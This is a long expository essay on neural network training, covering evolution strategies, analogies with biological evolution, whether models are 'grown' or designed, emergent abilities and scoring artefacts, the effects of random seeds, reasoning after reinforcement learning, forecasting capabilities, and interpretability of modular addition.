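The network that converts yards to feet shows how this works. Its single weight started at 0, and the slope of its error there was −24. Take σ as 0.1 and try one change in each direction, since Salimans and colleagues always tested changes in opposite pairs. The error is 33.64 with the weight at 0.1 and 38.44 with the weight at −0.1. If the score is minus the error, the estimate is:

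(1 ÷ 0.2) × (−33.64 × 1 + −38.44 × −1) = 24

The score rises as steeply as the error falls, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.4, as it did with gradient descent. The program needed only the two scores, not calculus. Two trials are enough for one weight, but with millions of weights the same method gives the rough directions that Zhang and colleagues measured.

Nothing in nature averages thousands of offspring into a single new parent, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A simpler procedure comes closer to mutation and selection. The program changes every weight of one network at random, keeps the change if the error falls, and sometimes undoes it if the error rises. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that when the changes are very small, this procedure amounts to gradient descent with random noise added.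 The average movement of each weight per trial is:

−(β × σ² ÷ 2) × (slope of the error)

The number β sets how strictly the program rejects harmful changes.

Every random change has an equally likely opposite, and if one lowers the error, the other raises it. The program always keeps the change that lowers the error and sometimes rejects the one that raises it, so the changes it keeps move downhill on average, and this tendency is stronger where the slope is steeper.

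In the yards network, with β at 1 and σ at 0.01, the weight drifts towards the right answer by about 0.0012 per trial and also jumps randomly by 0.01. The random jumps partly cancel, so after 100 trials they amount to about 0.1, while the drift amounts to about 0.12.

Selection can therefore follow a slope without calculating it. But Whitelam and colleagues proved this only for a single network with small mutations. They say that more complicated schemes, such as ones where networks form a communicating population or change their structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Natural selection acts on populations that mix their genes, in changing environments, so the proof covers only part of what it does.

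### Thirty trials for billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues trained large language models this way with 30 trials per step, though the estimate in the table had seemed to rule out such training. They started with models that had already learned to predict text and fine-tuned them (trained them further for a particular task) on Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

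An evolution strategy raised the share of puzzles that a model with seven billion weights solved from 31.2% to 66.8%. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached at most 55.1% with the same number of puzzle attempts. A half-billion-weight model that solved almost no puzzles before training reached 14.4% with the evolution strategy and at most 0.5% with the other two methods. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found a smaller gap when it compared an evolution strategy with GRPO on a different model and four tasks. The evolution strategy finished ahead by between 1.5 and 5.2 percentage points.

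With 30 trials and seven billion weights the cosine is 0.000065, which looks hopeless. But the cosine measures what fraction of the movement is useful, whereas improvement depends on how far the network moves in the useful direction. In the calculation by Dailey and colleagues, that distance doesn't depend on the number of trials. The sideways movement does harm only where the score curves downwards on either side:

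average gain ≈ (distance in the best direction × slope) − (α² × total curvature) ÷ 2n

More trials shrink only the second term, so once it is small, further trials bring hardly any benefit. On a Sudoku task, Dailey and colleagues found that the gain levelled off at about 30 trials. With that many trials, a seven-billion-weight model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful direction.

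They also found that for much of the training all 30 copies scored worse than the original network, yet the original kept improving. Random changes to billions of weights all have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers each copy's score by a similar amount. The remaining differences between their scores still indicate which directions are better. Smaller changes produced some copies that beat the original, but training was slower because irregularities in the scores obscured the differences. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging them.

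Natural selection could not have made progress under these conditions, because when every mutant is less fit than its parent, the mutants die out and the population stays as it was. So despite their name, the success of evolution strategies is poor evidence about how powerful biological evolution is.

So much random movement may do so little damage because a model can have far more weights than the problem requires. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that adjusting a small number of combinations of weights can be as effective as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a case in which researchers taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by updating 13 parameters. Salimans and colleagues had pointed out that giving a simple model two copies of every input doubles its weights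 without making the task any harder.

These explanations concern models that gradient descent had already trained on vast amounts of text. Starting from random weights seems harder. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576 and concluded that large populations were necessary. Their model predicted text slightly better than a network trained by gradient descent, although the two had different architectures. Dailey and colleagues trained a digit reader from random weights with only 16 trials per step, but it had just 60,000 weights.

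Other work suggests that fine-tuning can succeed with fewer than 30 trials per step. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved capable models with two trials per step after they stopped rescaling the scores. They blame the rescaling for some earlier failures, but do not claim that two trials are always enough.

The sideways movement can make a model worse at other tasks. Hoy and colleagues found that the evolution strategy changed the weights 87 to 107 times as much as GRPO did. After training on four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy's model had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on a test of general knowledge, while GRPO's had risen to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy's model gained 2.2 points and GRPO's lost 1.3, so the damage did not extend to every skill.

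### What training corresponds to in biology

Whitelam's result could be taken to mean that training is a faster kind of evolution, with gradient descent corresponding to natural selection and the trained network to the brain. On this view, an automatic search does most of the design in both cases, and nobody needs to understand what it finds. If this is right, engineers could build a thinking machine without working out how thinking works.

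Byrnes rejects this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He compares the program that engineers write to the genome, running the training to growing up and learning, and the trained network to the way an adult thinks. In his comparison, the engineers take the place of evolution, so nothing in the machine corresponds to it.

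The size of the human genome supports part of Byrnes's view. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared what a genome can hold with what it would take to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits in total. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits:

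10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times as much as the whole genome could hold, even without counting the strength of each connection. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing and adjusting connections. Similarly, Nielsen's 74 lines of code are compact rules for producing the 23,820 weights of his digit reader. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, which evolution can't do because the genome is too small to specify each connection.

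But compact rules can still produce a great deal of innate ability. Zador stressed that many animals can do complicated things soon after birth, before they have had time to learn. He thought that training artificial networks might as well be called "supervised evolution", because it has to supply what animals inherit as well as what they learn. His calculation rules out a genome that lists the brain's connections, but it doesn't show how much of human thought comes from learning.

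Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has a different objection to treating training as evolution. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he describes evolution as a search with two levels. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning is lost when they die, while selection slightly changes the mix of genes. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation of selection. Culture then let people pass on some of what they had learned. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

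Pope argues that humans advanced so suddenly because culture stopped most of what each person learned from being lost at death. AI developers spend most of their computing power on one large run, rather than training a network through a billion steps, deleting it and keeping only a small correction to the training program. He concludes that human history is no reason to expect AI to make the same sudden leap.

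The figures are rough, and no one knows whether an update in a brain achieves as much as an update in training. The structural difference doesn't depend on these figures, though. That difference is a good reason not to predict the speed of AI progress from human evolution, but it has little bearing on whether engineers can build a thinking machine.

In autumn 2025, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that language models merely imitate what people have written, whereas real learning comes from acting in the world and seeing what happens, as animals do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra foal can run soon after birth because it inherits most of that ability from evolution. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they first train a model to predict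 internet text, a stage called pretraining, which Karpathy called a "crappy" form of evolution. It gives the model a starting point for reinforcement learning.

Karpathy also distinguished two things that pretraining does. It gives a model knowledge, much of which a person would learn from other people during life. It also builds the machinery for using new information, including the ability to learn from examples in a prompt without any change to the weights. A person gets some of that machinery from the genome. Pretraining therefore doesn't correspond closely to either evolution or learning within a lifetime.

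None of the three mappings fits well with what happens after training. A person's brain changes as they think, and Byrnes suggests that someone whose brain had stopped learning would be like an amnesiac. A standard language model's weights stay the same while it answers questions. Byrnes expects AGI to need continual learning, in which case training would continue while the machine is in use.

Byrnes's mapping is the most useful for the question of who designs the machine, because it separates the learning procedure from what is learned. Evolution supplied the learning procedure for brains, and people write it for language models.

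| | Human brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall structure | Genes shaped by selection | Engineers |
| Way of learning | Genes shaped by selection | Engineers |
| What counts as success | Inborn drives, later shaped by experience | Engineers |
| Material to learn from | The world and other people | Text and tasks that engineers select |
| Individual connections or weights | Growth and learning | Gradient descent |

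### Grown or made

Engineers choose much more than the table lists. They decide how many layers the network has, how the program sets the random starting weights, how large each training step is and when to stop. After pretraining, they collect human feedback and set tasks with rewards for correct answers. Training determines the weights and thereby produces the internal mechanisms that turn an input into an output. It also produces abilities that nobody specified, such as judging whether a sentence describes a plausible event.

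Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this division makes "designed" the wrong word for AI systems, which their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) describes as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the process that adjusts a system's billions of numbers, and they can read every number, but they can't explain how those numbers make the system talk. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with DNA. A biologist can read a person's whole genome but can't tell from it how that person will think or behave. A company can therefore produce an intelligent system without understanding intelligence.

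Sean Trott, who writes about language models, finds the metaphor of growing a model useful but incomplete. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, he compares engineers to gardeners, who choose the soil, the seeds and the water but don't directly control how a plant grows. He likes that the metaphor leaves a role for people, since people grow crops on purpose. It also corrects the assumption that somebody must understand a language model the way somebody understands a toaster oven.

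Trott's reservation is that the metaphor doesn't explain what is missing from our understanding, and he prefers to state the gaps plainly. Researchers know a language model's training objective, how training adjusts the weights and what arithmetic the finished model carries out. They often don't know why learning to predict words produced some other ability, or which weights are responsible for it. To illustrate this, Trott imagines engineers who adjust a machine of cogs and levers until it gives off the right patterns of exhaust fumes, and then discover that it has also learned to drive.

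Another problem with comparing engineers to gardeners is that gardeners start with a seed whose genes came from evolution and plant breeding, whereas engineers have to write the nearest thing a network has to a seed. LeCun and colleagues, for example, built their knowledge of shifts and distortions into the digit reader's architecture. Calling a network "grown" describes its weights fairly well, but it gives people too little credit for the structure and the learning algorithm, which they designed in the ordinary sense.

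### Who should write the learning algorithm

Byrnes expects people to keep writing the learning algorithm themselves, even though they leave most of what it learns to automated design. He argues that automated design works best for things, such as image classifiers, that take little compute to run and are too complicated for a person to write. A classifier can run thousands of times a second and has to capture the many ways a truck can look. Testing a learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks on a supercomputer, and a person can write one because it works by fairly simple principles, such as the principle that things are often made of other things.

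He adds that engineers developed flying machines and robots by studying animals, working out principles and testing designs, rather than by evolving machines through automatic search. He also expects a learning algorithm that nobody understands to run much more slowly than one that programmers can inspect and improve. In 2021 he wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that he knew of no automatic search from scratch that had produced state-of-the-art results.

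Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) seems to support the opposite view. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Chess programmers had tried to write down how experts think, but a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. Researchers on Go, speech and vision had similar experiences. Building in knowledge helped at first, but it got in the way as computers became faster.

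"The Bitter Lesson" conflicts with Byrnes less than it appears to. Sutton wanted researchers to build in general methods of search and learning that could make discoveries about the world, rather than what people have already discovered. A person who writes a simple learning algorithm and lets it find everything else is following his advice. The essay surveys selected successes, so it can't establish that more computation will always beat better ideas.

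Jeff Clune, one of Zhang's co-authors, went further than Sutton in *AI-GAs* (2019), proposing that computers should search for architectures, learning algorithms and the environments in which those algorithms learn. He contrasted these AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) with the "manual path", on which researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then have to fit them together. Clune pointed to evolution as proof that a fairly simple search can produce general intelligence, which again raises the problem of how much computation such a search would need.

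Google DeepMind's search for a reinforcement-learning rule is a better test of Byrnes's claim, because it produced the kind of result he had found missing. Each agent chose actions and made several predictions, and the researchers did not fix in advance what some of those predictions meant. The meta-network took in a stretch of the agent's experience and produced targets for the actions and predictions. Ordinary gradient descent then moved the agent towards those targets. The search therefore had to determine what the agent should predict as well as how it should learn from those predictions.

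The rule discovered on 57 Atari games scored 13.86 on those games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. This score is the average of the middle half of the results. The team reported that the rule beat every existing one, including that of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, and took less computing time than MuZero. They found their best version with the equivalent of only about three full training runs across the 57 games. This makes Byrnes's point about the resources needed to test learning algorithms look weaker, at least where the environments are video games.

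Byrnes's broader claim is still partly right. The DeepMind researchers wrote the outer search, designed the agents' networks, decided what kinds of output the rule could use and kept gradient descent. But the search did more than adjust a few settings in a human-written algorithm, which was how he had described earlier work of this kind. People can also combine the two approaches, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, where language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test selects the best.

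AI systems have started to do some of the engineers' research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic was measuring itself, and it acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. Leading a piece of research could mean inventing a learning algorithm or testing one that a person had invented, so the figure does not measure how much of the next model Claude designed.

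## How capabilities appear during training

As language models get bigger and train for longer, their error in predicting text falls smoothly, but particular abilities often improve much less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did far better. The paper also introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that is present in large models but not predictable from small ones.

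One test in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing, and OpenAI suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the reason. PaLM, a Google model of the same general type, later scored well above chance when Google increased its size from 62 billion weights to 540 billion.

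The model size at which an ability appears can change. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. But other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different architecture. Wei and colleagues accept that better data or training could also lower the size needed.

Wei and colleagues listed abilities that engineers had not specified and that nobody had predicted from smaller models. They could explain why a problem with many steps might need a network with many layers, but they found few convincing explanations for the jumps in performance.

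### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in arithmetic, often single digits. An exact-match test gives a point only if every token is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

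chance that the whole answer is right = p¹⁰

| Accuracy on each token | Average number of wrong tokens | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

Raising the accuracy on each token from 0.5 to 0.7 hardly changes the score for whole answers, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the score from 3% to 35%. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the weakest model in the table would score zero about nine times out of ten and would seem to have no ability.

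Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors in real answers aren't independent, but their experiments with GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition roughly followed the formula. The models improved smoothly with size when the researchers counted wrong tokens. Even the smallest models did better than chance when the researchers kept the original scoring but added more questions.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. Like exact match, multiple-choice scoring has a threshold. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.33 to 0.35 while the most probable wrong option stays at 0.34, its score on the question goes from 0 to 1. The researchers also produced a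 jump on purpose in networks like LeCun's digit reader, which improve smoothly with size, by giving credit only when the network classified several digits in a row correctly.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models assigned to the right answer was already improving at sizes where their scores were still close to chance. But they doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose a category.

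Partial credit can be misleading as well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that can't do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters.

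Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities. I think their argument works best against the claim that these abilities are unpredicted. Someone who knows how accuracy on each token is improving can calculate when whole answers will start to come out right. The calculation doesn't explain how a network trained on text learned to get the digits right.

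### Jumps under smoother scores

Some jumps remain even when researchers use scores without a threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights at many points during training. They recorded the probability each model gave to the right answer on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, one in English and one in Chinese. That probability began to rise only once the model's pretraining loss, its error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. The loss predicted scores well regardless of model size, which suggests that size matters mainly because it helps a model reach a lower loss.

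The survey by Berti and colleagues describes another case, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. If the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it started to learn them. The change was just as sharp when the researchers measured it by loss.

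Other evidence on this point is weaker. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, but these include word length and vocabulary, which aren't abilities. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and presents it as a strong argument against the mirage explanation. The task shows that a real threshold can exist, but Schaeffer and colleagues never denied that. Because the threshold follows from the number of layers, researchers can explain it and, for that task, predict it.

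Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of publicly available models together and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. This doesn't rule out jumps in individual models, because the average will still rise gradually if different models improve suddenly at different sizes.

### The same training with different random seeds

Two runs of the same training program on the same data can produce different models because each run uses a different random seed, the number the program uses to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers usually train only one large model at each size, so they can't see this variation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models.

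In one experiment, researchers trained networks on addition examples of up to length 35 and tested them on length 40, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer sums and those that mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size.

This can make a gradual change look sudden. In the following made-up example, a successful network scores 90% and a failed one 5%.

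| Network size | Share of seeds that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

A fifth of the networks at size 1 already had the ability, but a researcher who trains one network at each size will probably see something like the last column and conclude that the ability requires size 3. In the real experiments, Zhao and colleagues could make the improvement look sudden or steady by picking different seeds.

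Networks also needed a minimum depth to succeed. No single-layer network could add longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded. The two groups also remained under a continuous measure of error, so exact-match scoring had not created them.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team took a finished model with half a billion weights, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all did about as well as random guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level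 consistently at 10%. The models failed mostly because they didn't answer in the required format, so this experiment shows chance affecting a modest skill rather than advanced reasoning.

In a grammar experiment, networks learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. Their examples fitted both the correct rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence, and a simpler one, which depends on word order. When most of the other training sentences favoured the structural rule, most of the six-layer networks learned it and scored 100% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Some learned the word-order rule and scored 0%. The engineers had specified neither rule, and the random seed helped determine which one a network learned.

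### Why an ability can start suddenly

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside networks at the moment an ability appeared. They used Pythia, a set of language models with copies saved at 154 points during training. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and each size was trained with ten different random seeds.

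Pythia models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer contains attention heads, which determine how much information each position in the text receives from each earlier position. How a head distributes its attention over those earlier positions is called its pattern, and the pattern is sparse if only a few positions receive most of the attention.

In one task, a network received a string of digits, then the beginning of the same string again, and had to continue it. For example, after 4 7 2 9 4 7, the next digit should be 2. One attention head can pass each position information about the previous digit, so the position of the 2 records that it follows a 7. A second head, working from the latest 7, can then find that position and copy the 2. A network that has learned only one of these steps still can't do the task.

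For most of training, the networks gave the right digit a very low probability. Then the probability rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, as several heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the useful positions. In some of the smaller networks this never happened. All ten networks with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned the task, and larger networks learned it earlier on average.

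To test whether the patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy that could do the task and inserted them into the previous copy. This recovered most of the missing performance. Because the two copies were consecutive, the experiment shows only what the earlier one still lacked, not everything the ability required.

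An artificial task shows why such patterns can be hard to find. The network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depended on whether an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. Knowing two of the three doesn't help predict the result, so a head that attends to only two of the right positions gets almost no reward. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16. When 16 of 32 inputs were relevant, there were about 600 million possible choices, and the networks made no progress within 10,000 training steps. They could still learn patterns that used only one of the inputs, or all of them.

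The error stayed level for long periods and then dropped each time the network learned which inputs mattered for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right positions, these level periods disappeared and the network learned almost immediately. The hard part had been finding where to look. (This differs from grokking, in which a network masters its training examples long before it does well on new ones.)

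The smooth fall in a language model's overall error fits this account, because thousands of small skills learned at different times would add up to a smooth curve. Baherwani and colleagues partly explain how models gain abilities that nobody specified, and they show why it is hard to predict exactly when those abilities will appear. But their language models had fewer than half a billion weights, and the tasks were simple. No one yet knows whether mathematical reasoning or planning begins in the same way.

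### Emergence from simple parts and from rich inputs

Krakauer and colleagues think no accuracy curve can settle whether an ability is emergent. They distinguish two ways complex behaviour arises. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules, and their interactions produce something complicated, as when molecules form a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs facts and rules from a complicated environment, and its parts adapt individually, as in organisms, economies and language models.

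Complicated behaviour is less surprising in a system that has absorbed complicated material, and a language model's abilities may largely reflect the text it trained on. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program that works only once its last part is in place also improves suddenly, without the improvement being emergent. They require emergence to bring a shorter description of the system, and to show that, researchers need evidence that the network has reorganised itself internally.

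The digit-copying task fits their example of the program well, since the model can't do the task until both heads are ready. But the researchers also identified the parts responsible and showed that inserting them changes the result, which partly meets Krakauer and colleagues' requirements. Berti and colleagues suggest also asking whether a description of those parts lets one ignore the individual weights. For most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued, nobody has run such tests.

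Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very good at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. A mathematician may calculate badly and still see that two problems have the same structure. Physicists, for example, have used one inverse-square law to describe gravity, electric forces and sound. On this view, intelligence means doing "more with less" by reusing a few compact ideas with little effort. They mention an experiment in which monkeys and people could both learn a set of associations by trial and error, but people could learn it within minutes from a spoken explanation. They accept that language models have many capabilities, but consider the models' intelligence unproven.

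Brains have to run on little energy and learn within one lifetime, while engineers can buy more computation and data. A trained system might therefore match people's results without matching their efficiency. Whether that counts as the same cognition depends on whether efficiency is part of intelligence. Krakauer and colleagues include it in their definition, but someone who only wants to know whether a machine can solve the problems that people solve doesn't have to accept that definition.

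Havlík, by contrast, holds that neural networks show genuine emergence of the kind found in physics, chemistry and biology, and that people arguing about scoring miss this. His main evidence is how sensitive networks are to small changes. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion affected the trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights again. He compares this to the weather, which follows fixed laws but can change completely after a tiny disturbance.

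Such sensitivity helps explain why seeds matter, but it doesn't establish emergence in Krakauer's sense, because a system can be hard to predict without having a simpler description. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a survey written mainly for physicists, takes a position between the two. McKenzie calls a property emergent if the whole has it and the parts don't, and nobody has established that unpredictability or sudden change is necessary or sufficient for this. By that standard, a network's ability to add can be emergent even if it develops gradually and researchers understand it completely.

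### Reasoning after reinforcement learning

The abilities discussed so far came mostly from predicting text. *DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that the company trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the required format, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own steps. DeepSeek used the phrase "aha moment" for a passage in which an intermediate version of the model stopped and reconsidered its approach.

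DeepSeek didn't specifically reward the model for reconsidering, and presented the behaviour as a surprise. But reinforcement learning may not have created it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's base model already produced this kind of self-correction. It may have learned to do so from the large amount of human writing in its training data, since people often write down their second thoughts.

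Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at the same problems. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better when they had one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when they had a large number of attempts. If a base model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is:

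1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ = 92%

Reinforcement learning could raise that 1% success rate to 60% by making a rare line of reasoning common. To a user, this would look like a new ability, although the model could already produce the solution. However, over many attempts a model can also reach the right number by bad reasoning, so a correct final answer is imperfect evidence that it already had the ability.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that extended reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks let a model solve some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. Together, these studies suggest that the self-correction in R1-Zero came largely from pretraining and that reinforcement learning made it frequent and useful. They don't settle how much new reasoning longer reinforcement learning can add.

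### Forecasting from smaller runs

Engineers can forecast a model's loss well, but forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder. Wei and colleagues cite loss curves that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a small training run gives useful information about one that uses millions of times as much compute.

Forecasting capabilities has worked in some cases. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company successfully predicted the model's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues (2023) had small models try each problem until they succeeded, which lets researchers measure success rates far too low to show up on an ordinary test. This addresses the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified,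 since a rise from 0.001% to 0.01% can reveal a trend long before the usual score rises above zero.

Another method is to fine-tune small models on the task of interest, which makes the jump appear at smaller sizes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) used this method to predict, in some cases, whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. The forecast for GPT-4 covered a much larger increase in computation, a thousandfold.

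The successes may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Loss isn't always a reliable guide to capability either. Berti and colleagues cite two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do after the kind of data changed.

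The experiments with seeds suggest that success at a given size is partly a matter of chance. If so, a forecast can at best give the probability of success. Estimating that probability takes many runs, and a company usually trains its largest model only once. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting the probability that a run succeeds separately from how well a successful run performs.

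Some gaps in forecasting have little to do with the mathematics. CSET notes that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smooth measures for abilities that had already appeared, and that such a measure is hard to find in advance for a complicated task, such as helping somebody plan a biological attack. People can also discover better ways to use a model after training. For instance, asking a model to work step by step improved its mathematics without changing any weights. Finally, researchers can forecast only the abilities they think to test, and training can produce others.

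## Writing a network's weights by hand and reading trained ones

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out. They can also set every weight by hand, without training. They have tried both approaches on a few of the same tasks, so design and training can be compared directly.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 53 hours, numbered 0 to 52, hour 17 comes 30 hours after hour 40, because 40 + 30 = 70 and 70 − 53 = 17. There are only 2,809 such sums, few enough for a small transformer to start by memorising the ones in its training data. Much later in training, its accuracy on new sums suddenly jumps, which is called grokking.

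Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such networks had learned. The network turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. On a clock with 53 hours, each hour takes up 360 ÷ 53, or about 6.79°, so 40 becomes an angle x of 271.70° and 30 becomes an angle y of 203.77°. They add up to 475.47°, which is a full turn plus 115.47°, the angle of hour 17. A full turn ends where it began, so the network doesn't have to subtract 53.

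The network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. It combines two angles by multiplying these numbers:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

= (0.030 × −0.915) − (−1.000 × −0.403)

= −0.430

Hours 17 and 36 both have this cosine, because they are mirror images on the circle. A similar formula gives the sine of the sum, 0.903, and only hour 17 has both that cosine and that sine.

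To choose an answer, the network scores each hour by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. Hour 17 scores 1, but hours 16 and 18 score 0.993. The networks widen this narrow margin by using several circles that turn at different speeds, so a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another. On a circle that turns seven times as fast, hour 17 still scores 1, but its neighbours score only 0.675.

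Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and by deleting particular frequencies to see what broke. They also divided training into three phases, in which the network first memorises answers, then builds the rotation circuit, and then removes what it memorised. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which summarises their experiment on a 113-hour clock, the parts of the general method were in place before test accuracy jumped, but the memorised answers interfered with them until the last phase. The jump therefore came from gradual changes in the weights.

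A programmer would write modular addition in one line and probably wouldn't think of using cosines. The engineers who trained these networks didn't specify the method, but once somebody had worked it out, they could check it like any other algorithm.

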